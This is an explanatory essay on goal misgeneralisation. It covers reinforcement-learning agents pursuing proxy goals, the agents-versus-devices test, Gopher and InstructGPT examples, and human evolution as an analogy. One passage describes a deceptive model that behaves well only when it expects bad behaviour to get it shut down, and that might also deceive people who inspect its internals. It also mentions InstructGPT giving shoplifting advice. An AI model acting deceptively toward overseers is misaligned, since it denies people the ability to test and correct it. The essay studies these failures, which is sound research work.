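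The detour lowers the value of the agent's reward even if it opens every chest in the end, because training discounted later reward by 0.1 per cent per step. At that rate, 100 extra steps reduce the value of the last chest by about 10 per cent. The game displays the keys already collected in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally did much worse by spending the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened.

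Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Most of the behaviour would also fit an agent whose goal is to open chests and which has learned to collect keys first. A tester could distinguish these goals by ending the episode once the agent has enough keys, or by subtracting a little reward for each key collected. The episodes in which the agent chased keys it already had are harder to explain as collecting keys first in order to open chests.

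### A rival explanation for the coin agent

An agent that runs past the coin could have learned to go right, or it could have learned to go to the wall. Every level ended in a tall wall, and in training the coin was always next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested the second explanation and found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

The training method builds an agent from an actor and a critic. Only the actor chooses moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to adjust the actor.

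To find out what the critic valued, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also worked out which parts of the image affected the estimate most, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. These results are hard to interpret, however. For example, buzz saws, which the agent has to avoid, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate.

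Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. This agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall. The actor had therefore learned something like "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall". The researchers call the actor's goal a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy.

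If we had inferred this agent's goal from its critic, we would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The result also suggests that improving the critic might not be enough to fix an agent, since what the actor learns could still differ from what the critic learns.

The test does not settle whether the actor has a goal. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the agent never had to learn what to do after reaching the wall. An agent with a simple habit of moving right whenever the way is clear would also have passed through all 114 times, and such a habit may not count as a goal.

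### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) offer a way to decide whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains a system's behaviour. They call a system a device if it is best described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if it is best described by something it is trying to achieve. Physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, which a goal of reaching the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go well, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

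To turn this into a calculation, the tester lists some possible goals and some possible devices and works out how probable the observed path would be under each. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, then

probability of an agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the path averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over the possible devices. An agent with a given goal takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so the tester does not need to know how often the agent fails to take a best action. Orseau and colleagues also allow for agents that change their goal along the way, as long as the changes are rare.

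Suppose a system on a grid takes ten steps to the right along an open row and reaches the end. If its goal was the last square, every step was the best one available. The probability of these ten steps is then (1 − ε)^10, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. If each of 100 squares was equally likely to be the goal, M_g is about 1/1,100, or 0.0009, because the other 99 squares add very little.

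A device could also produce this path by repeating its last move while the way ahead is clear. The device formula in *Agents and Devices* averages over every way of dividing probability among the four possible moves. For ten identical moves in the same circumstances, it gives a probability of 3! × 10!/13!, or about 0.0035. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 0.21.

This figure depends heavily on the list of possible goals. If the list contains only four squares, M_g rises to 1/44, or 0.023, and the probability that the system is an agent rises to 0.87, even though the path is the same. A path with detours around obstacles would be better evidence of an agent than a straight line, because detours are hard to explain as the behavior of a simple device.

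Langosco and colleagues built this criterion into their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new situation and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of path. In the table, a lower score means the path is more probable under that explanation.

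| Path | Agent score, −log M_g | Device score, −log M_d | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Unfamiliar start, random steps | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A difference of 15 between the scores means that one explanation makes the path about three million times as probable as the other. The criterion classifies the path to the goal's old location and the path to its new location the same way, because each clearly heads for a particular place. The reward distinguishes them, since the path to the old location earns little. The random walker also earns little reward, but the criterion classifies it as a device, so its failure is one of capability.

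The researchers generated these paths with rules they wrote themselves, not with trained networks. The lost policy, for instance, moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the one path it knew. The experiment therefore shows that the criterion can sort clear-cut cases, but not that it would settle a doubtful one like the coin agent. Langosco and colleagues add that it is generally hard to choose good starting probabilities for the possible goals, and that a group of agents does not fit naturally into either category.

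### Shifts that come from the agent or its companions

In the experiments described so far, the tester changed the world between training and test. Shah and colleagues also studied agents that change the world themselves. In one of their games, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each attack. If a monster reaches an agent that is carrying a shield, both the shield and the monster disappear.

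Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and were then tested for 200. There are almost always monsters around in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only while there are monsters. Later, the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are no longer useful. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields anyway, and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

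Their behaviour fell somewhere between the two goals. They collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always prefers shields. They also had the information they needed from training, since they had earned reward for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. None of these agents would have shown a problem in a test of only 25 steps, so a tester should let an agent run for as long as it will run in use.

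In another game, an agent earns 1 for every tree it chops down on a 10 × 10 grid that has room for 10 trees. When some are missing, the chance that a new one appears is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11

where n is the number of trees left. This comes to about 22 per cent with five trees and 9 per cent with one. When there are none, the chance is one in a million. The best strategy is to hold back when trees are scarce.

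This agent never stops learning, so its training consists of everything that has happened to it so far. At first it chopped so clumsily that chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of its world, and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. When Shah and colleagues ran a version in which trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down and never recovered.

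Counting chopped trees would be a poor test of what the agent was pursuing, because any agent chops few trees when there are few to chop. Shah and colleagues instead took the agent's policy at various points in its training and put it in worlds where every chopped tree came back at once. They then calculated

affinity = (policy's reward − random policy's reward) / (greedy policy's reward − random policy's reward)

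for each number of trees. A policy that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always goes for trees as fast as it can scores about 1. At the time of the collapse, the agent still had a clear affinity for trees when only one to three remained. By the end, its affinity was close to 0 with up to six trees and rose sharply from seven, and there were usually six to nine trees standing.

Other agents in the environment can also cause a shift, as they did for the agent that followed a bot through coloured spheres in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues took that agent from earlier research on learning by imitation rather than designing it to fail. In that research, an expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent had to carry on from memory. The agent earned no reward for following the bot, although its training included the separate task of predicting where the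 bot was. In the test, the bot stayed for the whole episode. A tester who varied only the terrain would have missed the failure.

Shah and colleagues' example with a language model involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, so the computer always asked for two values before it answered. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, even though its instructions were to give the result once all the values were known. The ten examples fit both "ask at least one question first" and "ask for whatever is missing", but the two rules lead to different behavior when an expression has no unknowns.

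### Which rivals to test

Any set of test results fits an unlimited number of goals. In the flight example, changing the learned weight on cost from 1 to 0.999 gives a different goal but would change almost no bookings. A tester can ignore alternative goals like this and concentrate on those that would lead to different behaviour in the situations the agent will meet.

The purpose of a test determines how thoroughly to look for rival proxies. Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that goal misgeneralisation happens, so they only needed to find one plausible proxy in each game. Predicting what the agent will do next also requires ruling out the rivals, as the test with the permeable wall did for the coin agent.

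The most dangerous proxies may match the target only under a condition that never varied in training, so nobody thought of it as a condition. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when this mostly meant booking restaurants. During the pandemic, it keeps booking restaurants and tries to talk the user out of a video call. Before 2020, few testers would have thought to try a pandemic. Shah and colleagues suggest systematically varying many such fixed features and recording what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralisation. Their own examples can't be used to estimate that fraction, because they designed many of them to produce the failure.

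Tests of behaviour also don't establish whether the reward was right. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have approved of the answer, in which case the reward was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had judged such answers inconsistently. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the case undecided.

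### How low counts as low

An agent has to do badly by the target before anyone can call its behaviour goal misgeneralisation, but neither of the two papers that established the idea defines how badly. Marklund and colleagues point out this gap, and their two reference points, baseline value (no agent) and orthogonal value (a course of events unrelated to the designer's wishes), offer a way to fill it. They call performance V η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

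V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

When η is 0, this covers any agent that does no better than having no agent. When η is 1, it covers only agents that undo all the advantage of the current situation and its expected improvement.

One example uses a 48 × 48 grid, where the designer wants the world's state to be near one square and away from another. People have already brought the state fairly close to the good square, and they will bring it closer if nobody deploys an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from how good the state already is and 3.7 from further improvement. Orthogonal value is 0, because a state chosen without regard to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one. An agent that achieves 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, while one that achieves 8 has done some good.

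The definition is more useful for an agent that can damage something valuable than for one in a video game, because it only makes sense if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, and in the coin game both are about zero. Whoever is judging also has to choose η.

Because V is an average, it can be high even if an agent sometimes fails completely. Suppose the baseline is 50, the orthogonal value is 0, and an agent achieves 100 in nine deployments out of ten but 0 in the tenth. Its average is 90, well above the baseline, although one deployment in ten destroys everything of value. If an agent's proxy fails only in rare situations, testers should judge the results in those situations separately.

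### Goals that no available situation separates

Sometimes a tester cannot build a situation where the proxy and target call for different behaviour, or can build one but cannot tell which behaviour is right. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma about the first problem. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under every distribution of situations available in training. They also assume that the goals diverge substantially somewhere else, meaning that every policy that is best for the second goal there does very badly by the first.

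The lemma concerns a training method that might return any agent that performs perfectly in training. If the environment is ambiguous between two goals, the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong one outside training. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. Its policies in training are best for the second goal and, because of the ambiguity, also best for the first. The method may therefore return this agent, even though it does very badly by the first goal outside training, where the goals diverge.

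The same reasoning applies to tests. If the two goals also lead to the same behavior in every situation the tester can build, the imagined agent passes every test. Adding tests helps only if the goals lead to different behavior in at least one of them.

The lemma does not show how likely this outcome is. It assumes that training could return any perfect performer, but real training methods favour some policies over others, for reasons such as simplicity and ease of perception. A tester who knows these biases may have good grounds for expecting the right goal, or the wrong one. But by the lemma, the tester cannot be certain of the goal from the agent's performance alone.

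Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the AI could be learning to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The tester can easily collect difficult code, but cannot score the AI's answers without already knowing where the faults are.

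Testers can partly get around this by planting a fault and hiding it from the engineer. They then know the right answer and can see whether the AI gives that answer or the engineer's. But this works only for faults that people can devise, and the AI may behave differently on faults they can't. The problem is worse if the engineer made mistakes in training that the AI could learn to predict. In that case, Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that every agent that performs perfectly in training says what the engineer would say, because the reward favoured doing so.

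A deceptive model poses a similar problem. If it behaves well whenever it expects bad behaviour to get it shut down, the tester has to convince it that it can get away with bad behaviour in order to separate the proxy from the target. Shah and colleagues propose looking at the model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, so that training can select models that do the right thing for the right reasons. They warn that this could instead produce a model that also deceives the people inspecting its internals.

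## Human drives as proxies for reproduction

People are the most familiar example of agents whose goals differ from what they were selected for. Natural selection spreads genes that help their carriers leave descendants, yet most people spend their days on food, work, friendship, sex, status and the children they already have. For most of human history, people who did well at these things also tended to leave more descendants. In this comparison, reproduction is the target and the drives behind these pursuits are proxies for it, although neither a designer nor natural selection intended that target.

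The target needs a more exact definition than "having children". Suppose moths lay 300 eggs each, and 1 per cent of light moths' eggs survive to breed, compared with 1.33 per cent of dark moths' eggs. Light moths then have a fitness of 3 and dark moths a fitness of 4. If the two kinds start out equally common and breed true, dark moths will make up almost 90 per cent of the population after seven generations.

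Genes also spread through relatives who carry the same copies. A child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting a given gene from a parent, and a niece or nephew has a one-in-four chance of carrying it. If a gene leads its carrier to give up one child and help a sibling raise three more, it loses half a copy on average and gains three quarters. Inclusive genetic fitness counts the copies spread through a carrier's own offspring and through its help to relatives. It explains how selection could favour care for kin even when that care leaves the carrier with fewer children.

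### Why selection would favour drives for intermediate goods

Tooby and Cosmides (2015), two founders of evolutionary psychology, write, "Organisms are adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers." An adaptation is a trait that spread because it solved a problem that recurred over many generations. Running away from a lion improves fitness, for example, while running towards one reduces it, so selection favours brain circuits that link the right information to the right behaviour. Once such a circuit is common, it keeps producing that behaviour whether or not the behaviour still leads to descendants.

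In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) warn against concluding that organisms seek fitness just because selection favours it. On their account, behaviour still serves fitness only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to the adaptation. Drives also adapt slowly to new conditions. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that a mental program of any complexity takes hundreds of generations to evolve, so even farming is too recent to have produced one. Simpler traits, such as some populations' ability to digest milk as adults, can evolve faster.

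This leaves open why selection did not produce a single overriding desire for descendants, which would seem to make hunger and lust unnecessary. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer with a model of an agent that makes one decision, such as whether to go after a risky meal. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It cannot observe p or q directly, but it gets a rough signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Survival is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth a further y whatever happens afterwards. It therefore eats if

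y + (estimate of p − estimate of q) > 0

Here y is the strength of the drive. If y is 0, the agent eats only as a means to reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y for fitness meets the condition

average of (p − q), whenever the agent estimates the difference at −y, = 0

When an agent is wavering between eating and not eating, the two should in fact be equally good. The agent benefits from a drive only if it misjudges such borderline cases and the drive corrects the error.

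In one example, p varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent sees it exactly. The chance q of surviving without the meal is always one third, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best drive is then y = 1/3. We can calculate how often this agent survives to reproduce and compare that with the rate for an agent that knows q.

| What the agent knows about going without | No drive to eat | Drive of 1/3 |
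|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| The true value of q | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The drive to eat helps the ignorant agent, which tends to underestimate the danger of going hungry, but harms the informed agent by making it eat every time, even when getting the meal is more dangerous than going without.

Selection could in principle have improved the agent's knowledge instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is much harder. A small mutation can make someone like carrots a little more, and that taste will spread if it helps reproduction. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a long search through a huge number of possible changes. People also have too few children to learn by trial and error which foods lead to healthy births. The worm-eating bird described earlier had a similar problem and also did better with a reward for something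 other than its target.

On this account, the strength of a drive depends on what the agent gets wrong, and is a poor indicator of how important its object is. Someone who likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't need a separate desire for courtship. The model shows that a process selecting only for reproduction can favour agents that value other things, and that those agents can be better at reproducing because of it. It does not establish that human drives arose this way.

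### Food and drugs

The taste for sweet and fatty food responds to the flavour, smell and sight of food. It developed when people often came close to starving and the available food was, in the words of an essay on Read the Sequences, "apples and roast rabbit". Cheap chocolate appeals to the same taste. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* notes that if taste buds pursued fitness, someone who had eaten too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but this does not happen.

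The World Health Organization estimates that 43 per cent of adults were overweight in 2022, including 16 per cent who were obese, and that adult obesity had more than doubled since 1990. Changes in work and travel probably account for part of the rise. The figures are good evidence that appetite no longer tracks health well, but weaker evidence that it no longer tracks reproductive fitness. Heart disease and diabetes mostly kill people after they have had their children, so a diet can shorten life considerably without much reducing the number of descendants.

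Samuelson and Swinkels also suggest why food in plain sight is so hard to resist. People who leave cashews in the pantry will finish a bowl of them on the table. Our ancestors could judge the danger of a hunt more reliably than whether food would stay plentiful, because they could observe signs of danger, while famine could follow many good years. A drive to eat that grows stronger when food is at hand overrides people's judgement about future food without sending them on reckless hunts. In a modern city, however, food is in sight for much of the day, and people are usually right to believe there will be more tomorrow.

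Companies sell more when they find recipes people crave, so shops gradually fill with foods that excite the taste more than fruit does. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call the general pattern proxy failure in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. When a system rewards or selects things by an imperfect measure of its goal, it creates pressure towards whatever raises the measure most easily, which often does little for the goal. In 1902, for instance, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had released them to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

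Drug addiction is an example of how a proxy can be gamed inside a single brain without anyone intending it. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, acts as one of the brain's estimates of value. Unexpected rewards cause bursts of dopamine, which strengthen the brain's preference for whatever led to them. Many addictive drugs act on the dopamine system directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking the drug. Its sensitivity to dopamine then falls, which leads the user to take larger doses and makes other activities seem less worthwhile.

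John and colleagues think that complex goal-seeking systems can hardly avoid using proxies. Such a system usually cannot observe its goal directly or foresee all the consequences of an action, but it must still rank its options. But they use "failure" to mean any divergence from the goal, even a small one. Selection also acts on the animals that rely on a proxy, and this can limit the damage. Females of many fish species prefer redder males, because red pigment tends to indicate good health. Some males have evolved a different pigment that looks much the same and may be easier to produce. If females who choose these males have weaker offspring, selection will favour females who are harder to fool.

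It can be difficult to tell whether a proxy has failed. Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. In one observed litter of opossums, 18 newborns reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for healthy offspring, and they count the newborns' unusually strong forearms as a way of gaming it. Critics deny that this is a failure. Settling the question would require comparing the surviving young with those that would have survived under some other test, or no test.

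### Sex, contraception and the wish for children

Sexual desire responds to attraction and pleasure, whether or not conception is possible. Before effective contraception, sex often led to pregnancy, but people can now have sex while avoiding it. Tooby and Cosmides note that many men will pay for sex with prostitutes who they believe and hope are using contraception, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate, even though a donation may well lead to a child. They add that in rich countries, people who can afford more children tend to have fewer, the reverse of what one would expect if people were trying to maximise their descendants.

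Birth rates have also fallen, from about 3.3 children per woman worldwide in 1990 to about 2.3 in 2024, according to United Nations estimates. In 2024, more than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself in the long run. The decline has causes besides the sex drive losing its connection with reproduction. Fewer children die young than in the past, so parents can raise the same number of adults with fewer births. Many people also limit their families because they want other things.

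A drive can fail to lead to reproduction in two ways. It misfires when people can satisfy it without serving that target, as when a couple has sex with contraception. It is outweighed when it still favours reproduction but other drives are stronger, as when a woman who would like a third child decides to keep her evenings free. One way to tell these failures apart is to imagine the drive becoming stronger. A stronger desire for sex would produce few extra births among people who use contraception reliably, whereas a stronger desire for children would produce more births because it would more often outweigh work, comfort and money.

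The desire for children has not disappeared. In a 2022 survey, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Women in many rich countries have fewer children than they say they would like, which suggests that the desire persists but other considerations outweigh it. The sex drive is a clearer case of a proxy failing, since contraception lets people enjoy sex without pregnancy and leaves the drive itself unchanged.

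Writers disagree about how new this is. Anthropologists have documented infanticide and fatal neglect in many societies, including some hunter-gatherer groups, and foragers have tended to have smaller families than farmers, who gain more from children's labour. Some writers conclude from this that people have always weighed children against other concerns and that modern couples are doing the same with better tools. But killing a newborn is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a pregnancy, which is dangerous and takes a great deal of energy. Even if the weighing is ancient, the ability to have frequent sex without going through pregnancy is new.

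The distinction also matters for repairing a trained agent. If the agent's proxy misfires, strengthening the proxy is useless or harmful, and the designer has to change what the agent responds to. If the agent instead has some desire for the target that other goals outweigh, strengthening that desire may be enough. How often the agent fails does not show which repair it needs.

### The missing desire for grandchildren

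A common explanation for why people do not care about fitness itself is that selection could not strengthen a desire for something early humans had no concept of. Biologists worked out the concept of inclusive genetic fitness only in the 1960s.

One forum writer challenges this explanation. Early humans could count their surviving grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours', and some other animals may be able to do something similar. Grandchildren are a very good proxy for fitness, so if lack of the concept had been the only obstacle, selection could have produced people whose main aim in life was to have as many grandchildren as possible. The writer finds no such aim in themselves. Picturing two grandchildren is a little nicer for them than picturing none, but picturing a hundred is worse, and the wish to read books influences their daily life much more. They do enjoy the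 way children work through their confusions, and want children's love and respect. The writer calls these motives, along with curiosity, comfort and status, "a collection of non-robust proxies".

The writer offers four possible reasons why a desire for grandchildren never took over:

- **Computation.** Working out how each friendship or meal would affect the number of grandchildren takes time and thought that ancestors may have spent better elsewhere.
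- **Intelligence.** Ancestors may have been unable to plan well over decades.
- **History.** Evolution modifies what is already there, and the existing machinery consisted of hunger, fear, lust and so on.
- **Genes.** Genes affect goals only through a long process of development, so there may be no small mutation that makes somebody care more about grandchildren.

The reply is that selection did instil some desire for surviving grandchildren, but could have strengthened it further only if people made plans for the sake of grandchildren, carried them out and succeeded as a result, and if the strength of the desire depended on genes that could vary. A failure of any of these conditions could explain why the desire is not dominant, so its not being dominant does not show which one failed, or that the common explanation was wrong about fitness itself.

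Samuelson and Swinkels's model supports the first two of the proposed reasons. A desire for descendants alone does best only in an agent that understands how its actions lead to descendants. In the table above, the ignorant agent that cared only about the target survived less often than the one with a taste for eating. Early humans who cared only about grandchildren might likewise have underestimated the danger of missing a meal. The writer's claim that they would have left more descendants than people with ordinary drives is therefore doubtful for the ancestral environment. It is more plausible today, when people know a good deal about nutrition and fertility.

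The comparison with a hundred grandchildren is also weaker evidence than it seems. Very few ancestors can have faced a choice between two grandchildren and a hundred, so selection had little chance to shape how people feel about the larger number. The writer's reluctance may show only how a desire works far outside the range in which it formed. It is also one person's report, and others may feel differently.

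A narrower claim still holds: an agent can be capable of representing a good proxy, and even have some desire for it, without that desire coming to govern its behaviour. Modern language models already have a detailed understanding of their designers' target, and whether they are in a better position than early humans is discussed below in relation to language models.

### The dispute over evolution as a warning

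Researchers who worry about AI often cite human evolution as a case where training for one thing produced agents that want another. The first of the argument's two parts, that people want things other than reproductive fitness, is fairly secure. Suppose a surgeon could replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that reasons more accurately about where to find food and safety, while keeping you just as attractive to partners. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but most people would refuse. Parents would also presumably go on loving their children if the children's DNA were somehow replaced with another material. People's behavior also supports this part of the argument. A few serial sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children, but hardly any other men try to, although it would take little effort. There would not be enough demand if every man volunteered,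 but that isn't why most men don't.

The second part of the argument is that if an AI valued human welfare only in the way that people value their genes, the future would contain little that people care about. This does not follow from the first part alone, because it also depends on how much power the AI has, how far it pushes its other goals and whether anything restrains it. The next section discusses one possible restraint, which is that the AI's various goals protect one another.

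#### Whether selection had a target

One objection is that evolution never optimised humans for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes light moths starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of the "light" version of a gene and 80 copies of the "dark" version. The breeder lets all 36 of the lightest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each of these contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, there will be 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing by the starting numbers gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness values only measure how strong that selection was.

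The traits that selection favors can change. Birds eat the moths they can see most easily, so in England dark peppered moths became common when soot blackened the trees, and light ones became common again when the air cleared. Some writers argue that evolution likewise selected people for a changing assortment of traits, such as sexual desire, care for children and perhaps an interest in art, rather than for a single purpose that people later abandoned. People still have these desires, though they may weigh them differently in different cultures. These writers conclude that human drives have been fairly robust, and that the goals of an AI trained consistently for one thing should be more robust.

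The objection is right that people were never instructed to maximize fitness, so they did not disobey. But redefining the target as whatever traits were selected makes it very hard for a proxy to fail. By this standard, the maze agent that kept going to the upper right corner after the cheese had moved was also behaving consistently, since training had reinforced exactly those movements. Some participants in the dispute describe the agent this way. The description is accurate and may help predict what the agent will do, but the agent still did not do what its designer wanted, which was to reach the cheese.

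Human desires have still stayed recognisable through such large changes. Modern readers can follow the motives of characters in Homer, and a Babylonian would probably have understood why people wanted to wipe out smallpox. However, stable desires can produce very new behaviour. The fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but for most of history nobody could act on them by manufacturing vaccines. Whether the desires have changed and whether the new behaviour serves a given target must therefore be checked separately.

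#### Whether human numbers count as success

Cannell takes the opposite view in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepting fitness as the target and arguing that humans have hit it. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. Cannell measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define the species. By that measure, humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. *Are humans misaligned with evolution* makes the same argument, presenting humanity as an excellent example of inner alignment. Some people do not want children, but Cannell thinks the outcome for the species matters and that nobody should expect every individual to match the target.

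One objection is that population size is the wrong measure, because natural selection increases a gene's share relative to its rivals in the same population. If everybody has ten times as many descendants, no version of any gene gains on another. The population can therefore grow enormously while most people pass up easy chances to make their own genes more common. The objection is correct about how selection works, but someone could still choose population size as the target for the comparison.

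Another reply, made in a long exchange with Cannell, is that evolution's record so far fits many targets, including copies of genes in physical DNA, copies in DNA or an accurate computer simulation, and copies in anything that does the same job. If people one day moved their minds into computers, they would score zero on the first target and perhaps very well on the others. The more an agent can reshape the world, the more such situations it can bring about. Cannell answers that none of this has happened, so it cannot count as evidence of failure. That is fair about the historical record, but judging whether a goal will hold requires considering situations that have not occurred yet, and past success under one set of conditions cannot settle which target a future change would serve.

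The two sides also use different standards. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* defines success as only avoiding extinction or a result close to zero, and Cannell considers it unrealistic to demand anything near the maximum. Human regret, in the sense introduced earlier, is very large, since most people could have many more descendants than they do. Yet the species is far above any sensible baseline, so the result is nowhere near catastrophic. An agent's owner would have to decide which of these measures matters, and for many purposes a system that achieved a modest fraction of what was possible would be acceptable.

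The drives that humans evolved as foragers kept increasing the population through the invention of farming, cities and modern medicine. This is encouraging because it shows that a set of proxies can keep working through a very large increase in ability. Birth rates declined later, once people could easily have sex without having children. A proxy's past success is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when a new technology removes the link between the proxy and the goal.

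#### Whether evolution resembles machine training

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training altogether. Evolution slowly changes the genes that help to build the brain and its reward system, and each person then learns from scratch. What people learn is lost when they die, apart from anything they have passed on to others. Training usually adjusts an AI's network directly, whereas evolution does not adjust the connections in an adult's brain. Designers can also inspect the AI's behaviour, add examples and correct the reward during training, which evolution cannot do within a person's lifetime.

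On this view, a taste for ice cream is an ordinary result of training, not an example of a learned goal going wrong in a new situation. A child eats ice cream, enjoys it and becomes more likely to eat it again, as one would expect of a learner rewarded for eating it. The child never learned in the ancestral environment. A child raised among foragers and a child raised near an ice cream shop start with the same reward system but receive different training.

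This objection identifies a real weakness in the analogy, which combines two of the faults that the first section kept apart. Evolution built the pleasure of sweetness into the brain as a reward, and that reward no longer matches fitness well. Within one lifetime, this looks like reward misspecification. A person can also learn a goal that stops matching the reward, as when someone keeps going to a favourite café after the food has got worse. This is closer to what happened to the CoinRun agent. Obesity and contraception mostly involve the first fault, so they are weak evidence about how often an agent with a correct reward will learn the wrong goal.

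Defenders of the analogy answer that modern language models also go through two stages, a long period of training and then a short period of use in which they adapt to the text they are given. They add that people can learn from another process's mistakes if their own method has the same features. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* contains an argument against relying on shared features alone. Evolution and AI development may have some causes in common, but those causes combine differently, so the same cause can lead to trouble in one and be harmless in the other. Anyone who draws the comparison therefore has to show that the particular mechanism is present in both.

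### Comparisons that carry over to trained agents

By that standard, human evolution most closely resembles methods that search for a reward or a set of built-in tendencies and then let an agent learn from them, as Singh and colleagues did with their simulated bird. It is less similar to training an agent directly on the designer's reward.

Human drives change the environment they operate in. People invented and sold sweets and contraceptives because their drives made these products attractive. The same applies to trained agents wherever an agent, or the people around it, can act on what satisfies the proxy. A tester who samples future situations as if they arose independently of the agent's goals will underestimate how often the proxy and the target diverge.

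A designer who notices that a proxy has failed can retrain the agent within days or months, whereas human genes have barely begun to respond to contraception. The speed of evolution therefore does not indicate how quickly trained agents can be corrected. The size of the gap between human behavior and reproductive fitness also does not indicate how far trained agents will diverge from their intended goals, since it depends on how much people know, what they have invented and the measure of fitness used.

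The human case shows that selection for a target can produce capable agents that value other things and sometimes sacrifice the target for them. But one species with one history is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and people chose this example because the divergence was already obvious. Estimating a rate would require many separate training runs under known conditions, which researchers can do with agents in mazes but not with humans.

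## Judging an agent with several proxies when its environment changes

An agent whose only goal is to go right stops collecting coins when the coins are no longer on the right. An agent with several goals might do better, because one goal could still serve the target after another stops doing so. For instance, thirst still leads people to drink the water they need when cheap sweets lead them to eat badly.

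*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the harm any one of them can do. In the brain, the hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, while other regions learn a wide range of more flexible goals. These goals often conflict, and the commentary compares the striatum, which helps settle such conflicts, to a parliament. On this account, the goals track evolutionary fitness better when they are balanced than when one takes over, as in addiction. People also form new goals when something blocks their old ones.

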